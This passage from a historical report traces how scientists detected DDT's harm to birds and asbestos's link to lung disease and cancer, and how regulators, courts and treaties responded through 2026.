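Biologists warned about DDT's effects on wildlife almost as soon as it went on sale. The US Fish and Wildlife Service was testing it in 1945, and two of the service's biologists, Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins, reported in 1946 that heavy spraying killed fish and birds. Rachel Carson, a biologist and writer at the service, offered *Reader's Digest* an article about the tests in 1945, but the magazine did not take it. Tests of heavy doses over days or weeks could not show how small doses would affect birds' breeding over many years.

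### Dead robins and *Silent Spring*

In the 1950s, American towns sprayed elm trees with DDT to kill the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease. At Michigan State University, the ornithologist George Wallace found robins dying in the spring after the trees had been sprayed. The robins had eaten earthworms that had fed on the fallen leaves. In January 1958, a friend of Rachel Carson's wrote to *The Boston Herald* about birds killed by aerial spraying. Kardas (2012), in *Silent Spring*, credits this letter with prompting Carson's book of the same name, published in September 1962.

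Carson argued that people were spreading long-lived poisons over whole landscapes before anyone knew their effects. She described how DDT moved up the food chain, killed birds and useful insects, and seemed to stop some birds from breeding. Bald eagles in part of Florida were producing hardly any young. In experiments, quail and pheasants fed DDT laid eggs, but few of the chicks survived. Carson could not explain why the eagles had so few young, because nobody had yet discovered that DDE thins eggshells.

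Her weakest evidence concerned cancer in people. She relied partly on individual cases of leukaemia in people who had used insecticides, and single cases cannot establish a cause. She asked for an end to the indiscriminate use of insecticides by people who knew little about the dangers, not for a ban on all insecticides. She wrote relatively little about malaria, though she warned that resistant mosquitoes were threatening the programmes against it.

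President Kennedy had his science advisers look into pesticides. According to the EPA, their May 1963 report was the first of four from government committees by the end of 1969, and all four recommended phasing out DDT gradually. The Swedish government paid for a laboratory to look for DDT in the environment. The laboratory started work in 1964, less than a year after the book appeared in Swedish.

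In 1966 the Swedish researchers found another group of persistent chemicals, the PCBs. Industry had been using PCBs for longer than farmers had been using DDT, but nobody had noticed them in the environment. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that people noticed DDT first because of the animals it harmed. DDT harmed birds, which many people enjoy watching, whereas the worst effects of PCBs were in seals. Only fishermen saw seals regularly, and they regarded the animals as pests.

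### Eggs in old collections

In the early 1960s, pigeon owners in Britain complained that there were too many peregrine falcons. Derek Ratcliffe, a biologist at the government's Nature Conservancy, surveyed the falcons and found that they had disappeared from much of the country. He had also been finding broken eggs, once rare, in peregrine nests.

By then DDT had spread so widely that he could not count on finding an unexposed population of falcons. But egg collecting had been a popular hobby for generations, and collectors had emptied the shells and recorded where and when they found them. Ratcliffe (1967), in *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, compared these shells with recent ones. Measuring the thickness of an intact shell is awkward, so he calculated an index from its weight and size:

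index = weight of the shell ÷ (length × breadth)

A lower index means a thinner or less dense shell. The peregrine index had been steady for decades, then fell by about a fifth, starting in about 1947. The sparrowhawk index fell by a similar amount. DDT had come into general use just before then. Dieldrin, a more poisonous insecticide that was also suspected, was not widely used on British farms until the mid-1950s, so it could not have started the thinning.

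The collectors did not know how their eggs would later be used, so they could not have chosen them to favor a particular result. Patterson's ice cores also preserved evidence from before an exposure, but they showed only how much lead was present, while the eggs showed the damage itself. But other things besides DDT changed in the late 1940s, and comparing the two periods cannot rule out all of them.

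Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reduced this doubt in 1968. They found the same decline, starting in the same year, in American collections. They also compared herring gull eggs from five states and found thinner shells where the eggs contained more residues of DDT and similar chemicals. In 1969 Robert Heath and colleagues fed captive mallards DDE. The birds' eggs had thinner shells and cracked more often than those of mallards on clean food. Other researchers got similar results with kestrels. Chickens, the most convenient birds to test, were far less sensitive, so tests on them could have missed the effect, much as tests on rats could have missed thalidomide's.

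By 1969 there was strong evidence that DDE thinned eggshells, but it was harder to say how much of each species' decline was due to DDT. Many British ornithologists think that dieldrin, which killed adult birds outright, did more than DDT to cause the collapse of Britain's falcon population.

### The lawsuits and the hearing

American use of DDT had already fallen 85 percent, from 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million in the early 1970s. The EPA attributed the decline to resistant insects, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions. The Department of Agriculture had cut its own spraying from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to about 100,000 in 1967, and cancelled many uses of DDT between 1967 and 1970.

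From 1967, the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund and other groups went to court to have the remaining uses of DDT cancelled. In January 1971, under a court order, the newly founded EPA issued notices cancelling them all. Its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, twice refused to suspend sales while the companies appealed, because he saw no immediate danger to the public.

Thirty-one companies asked for a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972. In all, 125 expert witnesses testified, and the transcript ran to 9,312 pages. On 25 April 1972 the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended keeping all the uses that the Department of Agriculture considered essential. He accepted that DDT could harm useful animals and that it moved through the food chain. But he concluded that it did not cause cancer or birth defects in people, and that the uses under review did not harm wildlife.

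Ruckelshaus overruled him on 14 June 1972. In his published opinion, *Consolidated DDT Hearings* (1972), Ruckelshaus found that DDE thinned the eggshells of certain birds. He relied on feeding experiments and the comparison with museum eggs, and noted that scientists had a hypothesis to explain the effect. The companies objected that laboratory doses were unrealistic and the statistical link was weak. Their main witness on this point was a graduate student with limited statistical training, while the other side had called Hickey and two other experienced scientists.

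The evidence on human health was much weaker. Mice fed large amounts of DDT developed tumours, and most of the cancer researchers who testified thought this meant it might cause cancer in people. Ruckelshaus called the possibility "remote and unquantifiable". He thought studies of people could hardly settle the question, because nearly everyone had been exposed and there was no adequate control group.

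Ruckelshaus then weighed these risks against DDT's benefits. About 86 percent of the DDT used in the United States was applied to cotton, and farmers had substitutes for DDT on cotton and nearly every other crop. The pesticide law required sellers to show that their products were safe, whereas Kehoe had placed the burden of proof on the critics of leaded gasoline. Ruckelshaus concluded that even an uncertain risk was not worth taking if farmers could avoid it at reasonable cost.

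The main substitute, methyl parathion, breaks down faster than DDT but is far more poisonous to the people who spray it. Four people had died when tobacco growers started using it. Ruckelshaus therefore delayed the ban until the end of the year so the government could train farm workers. The ban still moved some of the danger from wildlife to farm workers, at least for a time.

Defenders of DDT still cite the examiner's recommendation. A blog post, *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT*, disputes Steven Milloy's charge that Ruckelshaus "ignored the decision of his own administrative law judge." Ruckelshaus did reach the opposite conclusion from Sweeney, who presided over the hearing, but he published Sweeney's report with his own opinion, explained why he disagreed, and had the legal power to make his own findings. Much of their disagreement was about what the evidence had to prove. Sweeney wanted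 proof that the remaining uses were doing harm, while Ruckelshaus thought DDT's persistence and mobility made such proof unnecessary, since every use added to the same pollution. In December 1973 a federal appeals court held that substantial evidence supported the ban.

The order did not affect public health uses or exports, and it temporarily allowed DDT on onions, green peppers and stored sweet potatoes. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973), the EPA ended the last farm registrations on 16 April 1973. The EPA could still grant exceptions. In 1974 it let the Forest Service spray DDT against the tussock moth, which was killing Douglas firs in the Northwest. A year later it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton.

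### Eagles after the ban, and studies of people

The 48 contiguous US states had fewer than 500 known nesting pairs of bald eagles in 1963 and nearly 10,000 in 2007, when the government removed the species from its list of threatened animals. The ban on DDT was probably the most important cause of this recovery, but better protection of nesting sites and reintroduction programmes also helped. Peregrines recovered too, but conservationists released thousands of captive-bred birds, so their numbers are weaker evidence of what the ban achieved. In the Baltic, DDT levels in guillemot eggs fell after Sweden stopped most uses around 1970, and white-tailed eagles began to breed successfully again.

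Evidence about DDT's effects on people took longer to accumulate. A 2007 study by Barbara Cohn and colleagues used blood that Californian women had given while pregnant between 1959 and 1967. Among women who were 14 or younger when DDT went on general sale in 1945, the third with the most DDT in their blood were five times as likely to develop breast cancer as the third with the least. The study found no such link among women who were older in 1945. Exposure before or during puberty could explain this difference, as well as the mixed results of earlier studies, which ignored age at exposure.

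The fivefold figure is imprecise because the study had only 129 women with breast cancer and split them into smaller groups by age. The researchers also had to infer the women's childhood exposure from blood taken years later. In 2015 the same team reported that women whose mothers had high levels of one form of DDT during pregnancy also had more breast cancer. That year the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), raised its classification of DDT from a possible to a probable cause of cancer in humans.

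Spraying DDT in houses exposes people much more directly than using it in farming does. A typical house receives 64 to 128 grams of DDT a year, and researchers have found it in indoor air at least 84 days after spraying. One South African study found that mothers in sprayed villages were 33 percent more likely than mothers in unsprayed villages to have a son with a urogenital birth defect. The villages may have differed in other ways, and the researchers could not establish a cause. Unexposed people are also hard to find. Ten years after South Africa banned DDT in farming, Bouwman and others tested breast milk from an area there without malaria spraying, and every sample contained DDT.

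Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the evidence of harm to people is growing, but that DDT still offers the best protection against malaria in some places. Richard Tren and Donald Roberts, who support this use of DDT, dispute the Bouwman group's reading of the health studies.

### Whether restricting DDT cost lives to malaria

DDT saved many lives by controlling malaria, and some of its defenders blame Carson and the American ban for millions of malaria deaths. Health workers sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding. The parasite needs about 12 days to develop inside a mosquito before the mosquito can infect anyone, so spraying prevents malaria if it kills the mosquito within that time, even if she has already bitten several people. DDT's persistence, which made it dangerous outdoors, was useful indoors because a single application can last 6 to 12 months.

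Sri Lanka is the usual example of what can happen when spraying stops. The country had about 2.8 million cases of malaria in 1946 and, after years of spraying with DDT, only 17 in 1963. The authorities then stopped routine spraying, and by 1969 the country again had more than half a million cases a year.

Sri Lanka's epidemic shows how dangerous it can be to stop spraying too soon. The country stopped several years before the American ban, because malaria had almost disappeared and the international eradication plan called for spraying to end at that stage. When malaria returned, the authorities sprayed DDT again, but mosquitoes were becoming resistant, and in 1977 the country switched to another insecticide, malathion.

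Resistance to DDT was a problem well beyond Sri Lanka. Scientists had reported it in 1951, and it was one reason the WHO's member states gave up the global eradication campaign in 1969. Farming probably made it worse, because DDT sprayed on fields also reached mosquitoes and left the resistant ones to breed, so banning DDT on crops may have helped keep it effective in houses. Farmers also used far more DDT than disease control programmes did. US use peaked at about 36,000 tonnes in 1959, roughly six times the highest annual amount used worldwide against disease since 2004.

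Ruckelshaus's order did not prevent other countries from buying DDT for malaria control, and he wrote that the EPA would not presume to regulate their needs. The objection is stronger when applied to later pressure on governments to stop spraying houses with DDT. South Africa switched from DDT to pyrethroids, a class of synthetic insecticides, in 1996. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that resisted pyrethroids but not DDT, returned to the country, and in 2000 South Africa recorded more than 60,000 cases of malaria. The government brought back DDT that year, and cases fell.

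The change of insecticide almost certainly led to more malaria deaths. DDT was only partly responsible for the recovery, because South Africa also introduced a more effective malaria medicine and neighbouring Mozambique expanded its spraying. The same thing did not happen everywhere, and Bouwman and colleagues call the situation unique to South Africa. A worldwide death toll would depend on how many other countries would have kept spraying and how well DDT would have worked against resistant mosquitoes.

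The South African outbreak came while governments were negotiating the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, and some wanted a complete ban on DDT. The final text, in force since 2004, allows countries to make and use it only against insects that carry disease, and only where they lack safe, effective and affordable alternatives. Countries that do so must be listed in a public register and report every three years. The treaty's goal is to end the use of DDT, but it sets no date.

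The WHO had taken a similar position in 2011, saying that DDT was still needed because nothing else was as effective and practical, especially where malaria was most intense. But it also found that some people in sprayed houses had exposures above levels of potential concern, and it was particularly worried about pregnant women and breastfed infants. The WHO now regards DDT as a last resort.

### Who still makes and uses DDT

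India is the only country that still makes DDT. The state-owned company HIL produces it at one site in Maharashtra. *DDT*, a 2025 article on its phase-out by van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, reports that worldwide use against disease fell from 6,170 tonnes in 2008 to 369 in 2023. Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe used any in 2023. India stopped producing DDT for its own use in mid-2024 and said it would stop spraying it from April 2025 but continue to export it. If India has kept to its plan, South Africa and Zimbabwe are the main remaining users in 2026.

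Countries often gave up DDT because it no longer worked. Ethiopia, once a large user, switched insecticides after finding resistant mosquitoes. India replaced DDT in its campaign against sandflies, which carry visceral leishmaniasis, because they had also become resistant. In southern Africa, most malaria mosquitoes are still susceptible to DDT. South Africa uses DDT on mud and unplastered walls, and Zimbabwe alternates it with other insecticides to slow the development of resistance.

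Both countries also have to consider price, because the newest insecticides cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT. Labour and transport make up most of the cost of spraying, so switching would add only 16 to 24 percent to the cost of protecting each person. That increase is modest for a well-funded programme, but these programmes are short of money. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* describes cuts in foreign aid, and floods in early 2026 that increased malaria in both countries. South Africa pays for almost all of its own programme, so it has to find any extra money itself.

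In 2025 the Stockholm Convention's members concluded that countries relying on DDT might still need it, but "only in very specific settings". The convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* lists a review of that need for September 2026, ahead of the members' next evaluation in 2027.

### The three intervals

| Interval | Farm use | Disease control |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 22 to 24 years, from general sale in 1945 to the eggshell studies of 1967 to 1969 | 23 to 25 years, from the Naples campaign of 1943–44 to the same studies |
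| Reversal lag | 3 to 5 years, to the American ban at the end of 1972 | 27 to 29 years, to South Africa's withdrawal in 1996, which lasted until 2000 |
| Tail | About 31 years, to the Stockholm Convention's entry into force in 2004 | Not yet over in 2026 |

The date of detection is given as a range because it rests on two wildlife studies: Ratcliffe's comparison of old and new eggs in 1967 and the mallard experiment that tested the cause in 1969. Experts still disagree about the evidence on the health of people in sprayed houses, so harm to them has no agreed date of detection.

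South Africa was a much smaller market than India, and its withdrawal did not last. If only lasting withdrawals by large users counted, the reversal lag for disease control would end in about 2010, when Ethiopia banned DDT. But Ethiopia had already switched insecticides because of resistance.

The end date for farm use is the date it was banned. Traders have since sold DDT illegally to farmers in some countries, and there were reports of widespread farm use in North Korea.

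## Asbestos: a century of warnings and a ban still incomplete

Miners at Thetford in Canada began digging asbestos in 1879, and in 1898 a British factory inspector reported that its dust was harming workers. In 2025, four countries were still mining it in large amounts. Some countries gave up DDT because insects became resistant to it, but asbestos remained effective, so people had little reason to abandon it except the disease it caused and the cost of compensating victims.

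### The mineral and its uses

Asbestos is a group of six silicate minerals that form bundles of long, thin fibres. Chrysotile (white asbestos) is a serpentine mineral. The other five are amphiboles, of which industry mainly used crocidolite (blue asbestos) and amosite (brown asbestos). A fibre as thick as a human hair contains about 2 million finer ones. Cutting or rubbing the material releases these finer fibres, which are so thin that only an electron microscope can measure them accurately.

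Asbestos fibres resist heat and strengthen the products that contain them. Builders mixed them into cement sheets and pipes, shipyards wrapped them around boilers and steam pipes, and carmakers put them in brake linings. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, reports that manufacturers had developed more than 100 products within 20 years of the first mining. By the early 1960s there were over 3,000 recorded uses.

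Some of these uses saved lives. One writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. The estimate sounds promotional, but fire was a real danger, and later defenders of asbestos could cite that danger.

### Three diseases and their latencies

Asbestos causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing steadily harder and can lead to heart failure. It also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis.

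*Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) describes how asbestos fibres probably cause cancer. Fibres that stay in the lung keep it inflamed and generate free radicals, which damage the genes of nearby cells. The fibres also disturb the processes that control when cells divide and die. Tobacco smoke makes this worse by making it harder for the lungs to clear the fibres. The fibres also help lung cells absorb cancer-causing chemicals from the smoke, though smoking does not cause mesothelioma.

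| Disease | Exposure usually needed | Typical delay after first exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 10 years or more | Often decades; death after 46 years on average in one group of insulation workers |
| Lung cancer | 10 years or more | 20 to 25 years |
| Mesothelioma | Sometimes only a few months | About 40 years |

The average of 46 years comes from only 12 deaths, which occurred 32 to 59 years after the men first worked with asbestos. Heavily exposed factory workers could die of asbestosis much sooner.

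### From Lucy Deane to the rules of 1931

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, listed asbestos work in 1898 among four dusty trades that were plainly dangerous. She reported that doctors had attributed some workers' lung injuries to their jobs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane also explained that the harm was easy to miss because every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive. Only death statistics would show how many of their workmates had died, and nobody collected them. Women inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910, and officials ignored those too.

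In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on industrial disease in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took considerable trouble to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes without checking the man's story or examining the other workers at his factory. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

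By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers. They could act on a suspicion because refusing a customer cost them little. British factory inspectors needed evidence that would justify imposing costs on employers, and when they looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917, they decided they did not have enough.

Stronger evidence came from towns with asbestos factories. Nellie Kershaw, who had worked for Turner Brothers in Rochdale, died in 1924, and a pathologist published her case. Her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 similar cases a year. More medical reports followed, and in 1928 the government asked Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, a factory inspector, to investigate.

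Merewether and Price examined 363 workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter of them had asbestosis. The proportion was 66 percent among those with at least 20 years in the job, and nobody with less than four years had the disease. Merewether and Price could link the disease to the dust without an unexposed group because they compared workers with different lengths of service. Their figures were probably too low, because they examined only current employees and missed people who had already left because of illness.

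In 1931 the British government issued the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. The rules covered only certain manufacturing processes and left out the people who installed or removed insulation, who often worked in dustier conditions. Officials brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. A new dust limit for factories, set in 1969, still did not account for cancer, and Julian Peto, who studied asbestos disease, later calculated that about one in ten workers would develop asbestosis under it.

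### Lung cancer

Doctors in the United States, Britain and Germany described lung cancer in people with asbestosis during the 1930s. In 1938 two German researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, estimated that about 12 percent of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer. They also produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled chrysotile. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer a compensable disease for workers who also had asbestosis. Greenberg (1999) reports in *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers* that German scientists by then agreed asbestos was the cause.

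British experts took longer to accept that asbestos caused lung cancer. Autopsies had found lung cancer in 13 percent of people with asbestosis but only 1 percent of those with silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. The difference pointed to asbestos, but doctors are more likely to autopsy unusual deaths, so critics could argue that the figures exaggerated the risk.

Richard Doll, an epidemiologist, avoided that problem by starting with a list of workers. Turner Brothers had asked him in 1953 to study its Rochdale factory. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they might inhale asbestos, and compared their deaths with the number expected from national death rates. Thirty-nine had died, against an expected 15.4, including eleven from lung cancer, against an expected 0.8. Chance could hardly explain so large an excess of lung cancer, even with so few deaths.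 Doll published in 1955, despite attempts by the company's directors to stop him.

Smoking complicated later studies because many asbestos workers smoked and smoking was causing far more lung cancer than before. In 1979 Hammond and colleagues reported that asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about fivefold, smoking alone about tenfold, and both together more than fiftyfold. Adding the two extra risks would have given about fourteenfold. Researchers still disagree about how strongly the two interact. Klebe and colleagues favour multiplying the risks, but they also discuss a study of 2,377 North American insulation workers. In that study, smokers with asbestosis had about 37 times the normal risk, while smokers without visible asbestosis had about 14 times, close to what adding would predict. The disagreement affects compensation for individual smokers, but by all of these figures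 asbestos workers had a higher risk than other people with the same smoking habits.

### Mesothelioma and the insulation workers

In the 1950s, a South African doctor named Sleggs noticed an unusual number of tumours of the chest lining among people from an asbestos-mining area. He sent samples to J. C. Wagner, a pathologist, and the two travelled through the mining districts asking families and colleagues where the patients had lived and worked. They traced earlier asbestos exposure in all but two of 47 mesothelioma cases. Wagner and his colleagues published their findings in 1960.

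Many of these patients had never worked with asbestos, and some had only played on mine waste as children. Mesothelioma is so rare elsewhere that such a cluster needed an explanation, much as phocomelia had in Germany, even though the researchers had no comparison group and many people in a mining district will have had some contact with asbestos.

In London, Newhouse and Thompson then studied 76 people with mesothelioma, using hospital records that went back to 1917. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the others had lived within half a mile of the Cape company's asbestos factory.

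The risk to tradesmen became clearer when *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) reported on men who fitted insulation in New York and New Jersey. Irving Selikoff had seen asbestos disease in most of his patients from one factory, but could not get the company's records. The insulation workers' union had its own records, and he and his colleagues listed all 632 men on its rolls at the end of 1942. They followed the men for 20 years, including those who had left the trade.

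The researchers started counting each man 20 years after his first exposure. They then calculated how many deaths to expect if the men had died at the same rates as other white American men of the same age.

| Years | Deaths from all causes | Expected | Deaths from cancer of the lung or pleura | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
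| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

In the first five years the men seemed healthier than average. They had all been fit enough to work in 1942, and the general population includes people too ill to hold a job. A study that ended in 1947 and looked only at total deaths could have concluded that insulation work was safe. In the last five years, deaths were about 60 percent above the expected number.

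Over the whole period, 45 men died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 6.6 expected. Selikoff and colleagues did not know how many of the dead men had smoked, but they calculated that if every man had smoked at least a pack a day, the lung cancer rate would have been about 3.4 times the national average. The actual rate was 6.8 times the average. Four of the 255 deaths were from mesothelioma.

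These men had lighter and less regular exposure than factory workers, often to materials containing 2 to 20 percent asbestos. Rules written for factories did not cover much of their work. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

### Why use kept growing

World use rose from about 500,000 tons a year in the early 1930s to 2.5 million in the early 1960s, and kept rising after Selikoff's study. American consumption peaked in 1973, and imports into what became the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s. In *Asbestos*, Taenzer dates the worldwide peak in sales to 1980, fifty years after Merewether and Price's report.

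Because asbestos diseases have a long latency, manufacturers could answer each new finding by saying that it described conditions that no longer existed. Workers who were sick in the 1950s had inhaled dust in the 1920s and 1930s, and factories had since become cleaner. Nobody could refute the manufacturers' claim until people who had worked only in the cleaner factories had been exposed for decades, and by then the factories had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

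Doll's study was open to this reply because a man who joined the Rochdale factory just after the 1931 rules had completed only about 20 years there when Doll began, which was too soon for many lung cancers to have appeared. Doll did find less risk among men who had spent less time in the old conditions. In 1964, researchers reporting on the same factory suggested that its special dangers might have been completely eliminated. Lower dust probably did reduce the risk, but they had not followed enough men for long enough to conclude that the risk was gone.

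Surviving retirees also made asbestos work look safer than it was. When Gee visited British plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers told him about former colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. Such examples left out the workers who had died, as Deane had pointed out in 1898.

Companies made the evidence harder to obtain. Around 1949 the industry had two unpublished American reports of extra cancers in mice that had breathed asbestos. Turner Brothers had investigated cancer among its workers three times and found nothing, but the company doctor admitted he knew no statistics. His failure to find a risk may have been honest. The directors' attempt to suppress Doll's findings is harder to excuse, because they had commissioned the study and knew the result.

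A former director of Johns Manville, once the world's largest asbestos company, later argued that proper research, warnings and dust control could have saved lives and probably the business. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1982 because of claims over asbestos disease. Until the claims arrived, workers, their families and public health services had borne most of the cost of the disease. Turner Brothers was still paying some widows £1 a week under arrangements that had barely changed since the 1930s.

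Replacing asbestos was often possible. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. In 1967 *The Lancet* nevertheless called it ludicrous to ban a material that could "save more lives than it can possibly endanger". It offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable, and it badly underestimated the number of deaths. Asbestos was cheap, partly because its price did not include the cost of those deaths, and producers' cartels had worked to slow the spread of alternatives.

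### Whether chrysotile can be used safely

As evidence against blue and brown asbestos accumulated, producers argued that chrysotile was much less dangerous and that workers could use it safely if employers controlled the dust. Almost all the asbestos sold in this century is chrysotile.

It has some scientific support. In 2000, Hodgson and Darnton reviewed 17 groups of workers and thought it strongly arguable that chrysotile poses little or no risk of lung cancer below some level of exposure. They thought any such level for the amphiboles must be very low. Miners and millers in Quebec, who handled chrysotile, had relatively little lung cancer.

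But textile workers in Charleston, South Carolina, used almost only Canadian chrysotile and had a risk 30 to 50 times greater than the Quebec miners. Nobody has fully explained the difference, but it suggests that the danger depends on how people process and handle the fibres. A safe record in a mine is therefore weak evidence that a textile mill or a building site is safe. In *Mortality due to respiratory system disease and lung cancer among female workers*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2022) examined 2,964 deaths in a Chinese asbestos-processing city and concluded that women who had worked with chrysotile were at high risk of several cancers. They relied on relatives to describe each person's exposure, so some people may be in the wrong group.

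The International Agency for Research on Cancer had concluded by 1986 that all three main types of asbestos cause cancer and that no safe level was known. This does not prove that every exposure is dangerous, since very small risks are hard to detect. But the case for continued use depends on both the fibre's strength and someone controlling the dust whenever a builder saws a cement sheet or a mechanic replaces a brake, for as long as the product lasts. Britain struggled to enforce its rules even in a few factories.

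After France banned asbestos in 1997, Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, arguing for controlled use instead. The organisation's judges rejected this argument in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. They found that nobody had shown controlled use to be effective, and that workers would still face a significant risk. They also held that a government may base a health measure on a respected minority scientific opinion. The rulings allowed France to keep its ban but did not resolve the scientific dispute over exactly how potent chrysotile is.

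### National bans and the European Union

The early bans covered the most dangerous types and uses. Sweden banned crocidolite in 1973. *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* describes how, in 1969, Anders Englund, a doctor at a national public health institute, began studying the occupations of patients in the national cancer register. His early results showed a cluster of mesothelioma among building workers. In September 1975 Englund, by then medical adviser to the trade union confederation, reported another cluster among former employees of a locomotive factory that had used crocidolite as insulation. The findings received wide publicity, and by 1986 Sweden had banned nearly all uses of asbestos.

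Partial measures did not always reduce consumption. In 1975 Japan banned asbestos spraying in principle and encouraged companies to replace asbestos with other materials, starting with crocidolite uses. *Experience of Japan in Achieving a Total Ban on Asbestos* reports that imports rose again in the late 1980s.

In Britain, a television documentary did more to speed up regulation than any new study. A government committee had recommended stricter controls in 1979, but ministers had not introduced them. In 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast a two-hour film about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months at a Cape factory. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. In response to the film, the government adopted the committee's recommendations, and it lowered the dust limits in 1984.

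Germany and the Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Germany had used about 260,000 tonnes a year in the 1970s. Britain decided on a full ban in 1998, and the European Union adopted one in 1999, giving member states until 2005 to apply it.

A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 people whom asbestos was expected to kill or injure in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace commissioned the study, and the estimate depends on how quickly Dutch builders would have found substitutes in the 1960s, which nobody can know. Even if the true figure is half the estimate, thousands of people lost their health or their lives because of the 28-year delay in banning asbestos.

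Producers meanwhile defended their markets elsewhere. Laurie Kazan-Allen, who campaigns for a worldwide ban, writes in *The Precautionary Principle* that when Chile decided to ban asbestos, Prime Minister Jean Chrétien of Canada telephoned the Chilean president to ask him not to sign the law.

### The American rules and the courts

In 1989 the EPA issued a rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) to phase out almost every asbestos product. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, finding that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures. National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026) says the decision discouraged the EPA from restricting existing chemicals for decades. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and asbestos was the standard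 example of why the change was needed.

Americans largely stopped using asbestos anyway. Annual US consumption fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to no more than 500 tonnes in any year since 2018, according to *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey data sheet (Flanagan, 2026). Flanagan attributes the decline to health concerns and legal liability, which made substitutes more attractive. An insulation worker had won a case against manufacturers in the Fifth Circuit in 1973, and many thousands of claims followed. Compensation claims thus did much of what the 1989 rule was meant to do, but only after people had fallen ill.

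In March 2024 the EPA tried again, with a rule banning the remaining uses of chrysotile. The largest was in chlorine plants, which use asbestos diaphragms to keep chlorine apart from sodium hydroxide. Most of these plants must switch to other materials by 2029 and the rest by 2036. The rule also covers brakes and gaskets. Its last exemption, for gaskets used in disposing of nuclear material, ends in 2037. Importing raw asbestos became illegal in May 2024. In 2025 the EPA began to reconsider the rule but dropped the effort in July.

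Chemical industry associations asked the courts to strike down the parts that affected their members. The United Steelworkers union wanted interim protection for more chemical workers, and a group of public health organisations, doctors and firefighters wanted the EPA to ban other types and uses of asbestos. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all their petitions on 19 November 2026.

Engelhardt (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had standing. To have standing, a party must show that the rule causes it a real or imminent injury that a court could remedy. The judges raised the issue themselves a few days before the hearing, since the EPA had not. The industry associations had offered little more than the claim that the rule plainly affected their members, without identifying those members or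 their injuries. Olin, a chemical company that had sued directly, had withdrawn in May.

The union and health groups failed for related reasons. The union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's account of the ruling. The firefighters cited data showing twice the usual rate of mesothelioma among them, but the court considered their future harm too speculative. A requirement of imminent injury is difficult to meet for a disease that takes about 40 years to appear.

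The asbestos rule remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. Earlier in 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, because the agency had exceeded its authority in how it judged and regulated the risk. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that the asbestos judges expressly declined to discuss what *East Fork* would mean for later cases.

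Some of its requirements already apply. The American Chemistry Council (2026), one of the industry challengers, told the court in May that key deadlines had passed. Since November 2024, for example, chlorine plants have had to keep airborne chrysotile below an interim limit.

The 2024 rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings. The EPA had excluded this material from its first assessment until another appeals court ruled in 2019 that it could not. In late 2024 the agency concluded that disturbing old asbestos without protection posed an unreasonable risk, which obliged it to propose a second rule. It missed the deadline, and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a campaign group, sued. In June 2026 the EPA asked building owners, workers and others for more information and said it would propose the rule by 3 June 2027. A final rule would take longer.

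### Where people still mine and use asbestos

Flanagan estimates world production in 2025 at 960,000 tonnes:

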